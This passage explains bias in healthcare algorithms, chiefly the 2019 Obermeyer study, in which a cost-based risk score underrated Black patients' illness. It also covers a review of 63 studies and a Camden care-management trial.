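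If the program misses 10% of bleeds in one group of patients and 20% in another, twice as large a share of the second group's bleeds will be pushed back in the reading queue. If the radiologist still diagnoses them all correctly, an audit of final diagnoses would show no bias.

### The care-management algorithm

An algorithm can also decide who receives a service. Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case of bias in such decisions in *Science* in 2019. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically considered patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors about others above the 55th percentile.

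The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The algorithm therefore scored them as healthier than they were.

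Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to compare the scores with actual illness. At the score that led to automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same later costs, so an audit that checked calibration against cost would have found nothing wrong.

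Doctors corrected the scores slightly when they decided whom to enrol, but much less than a better algorithm would have. When the researchers trained a version to predict the number of chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of patients in the top 3% of scores rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Under the original score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. In data on about 3.7 million patients, the combined score cut this excess by 84%. This test used existing records and did not measure whether patients became healthier.

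In 2024, a review by Siddique and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* examined 63 studies of how healthcare algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities. Some algorithms narrowed the gaps, others preserved or widened them, and some made no clear difference. Most were modelling studies, and only one was a randomised trial.

Being selected may not help a patient much either. In a trial published in 2020, Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 frequently hospitalised patients in Camden, New Jersey, to a care-management programme or to usual care. Within six months, 62.3% of patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of those receiving usual care. A fairer algorithm can give more places to sicker patients, but whether their health improves depends on the programme.
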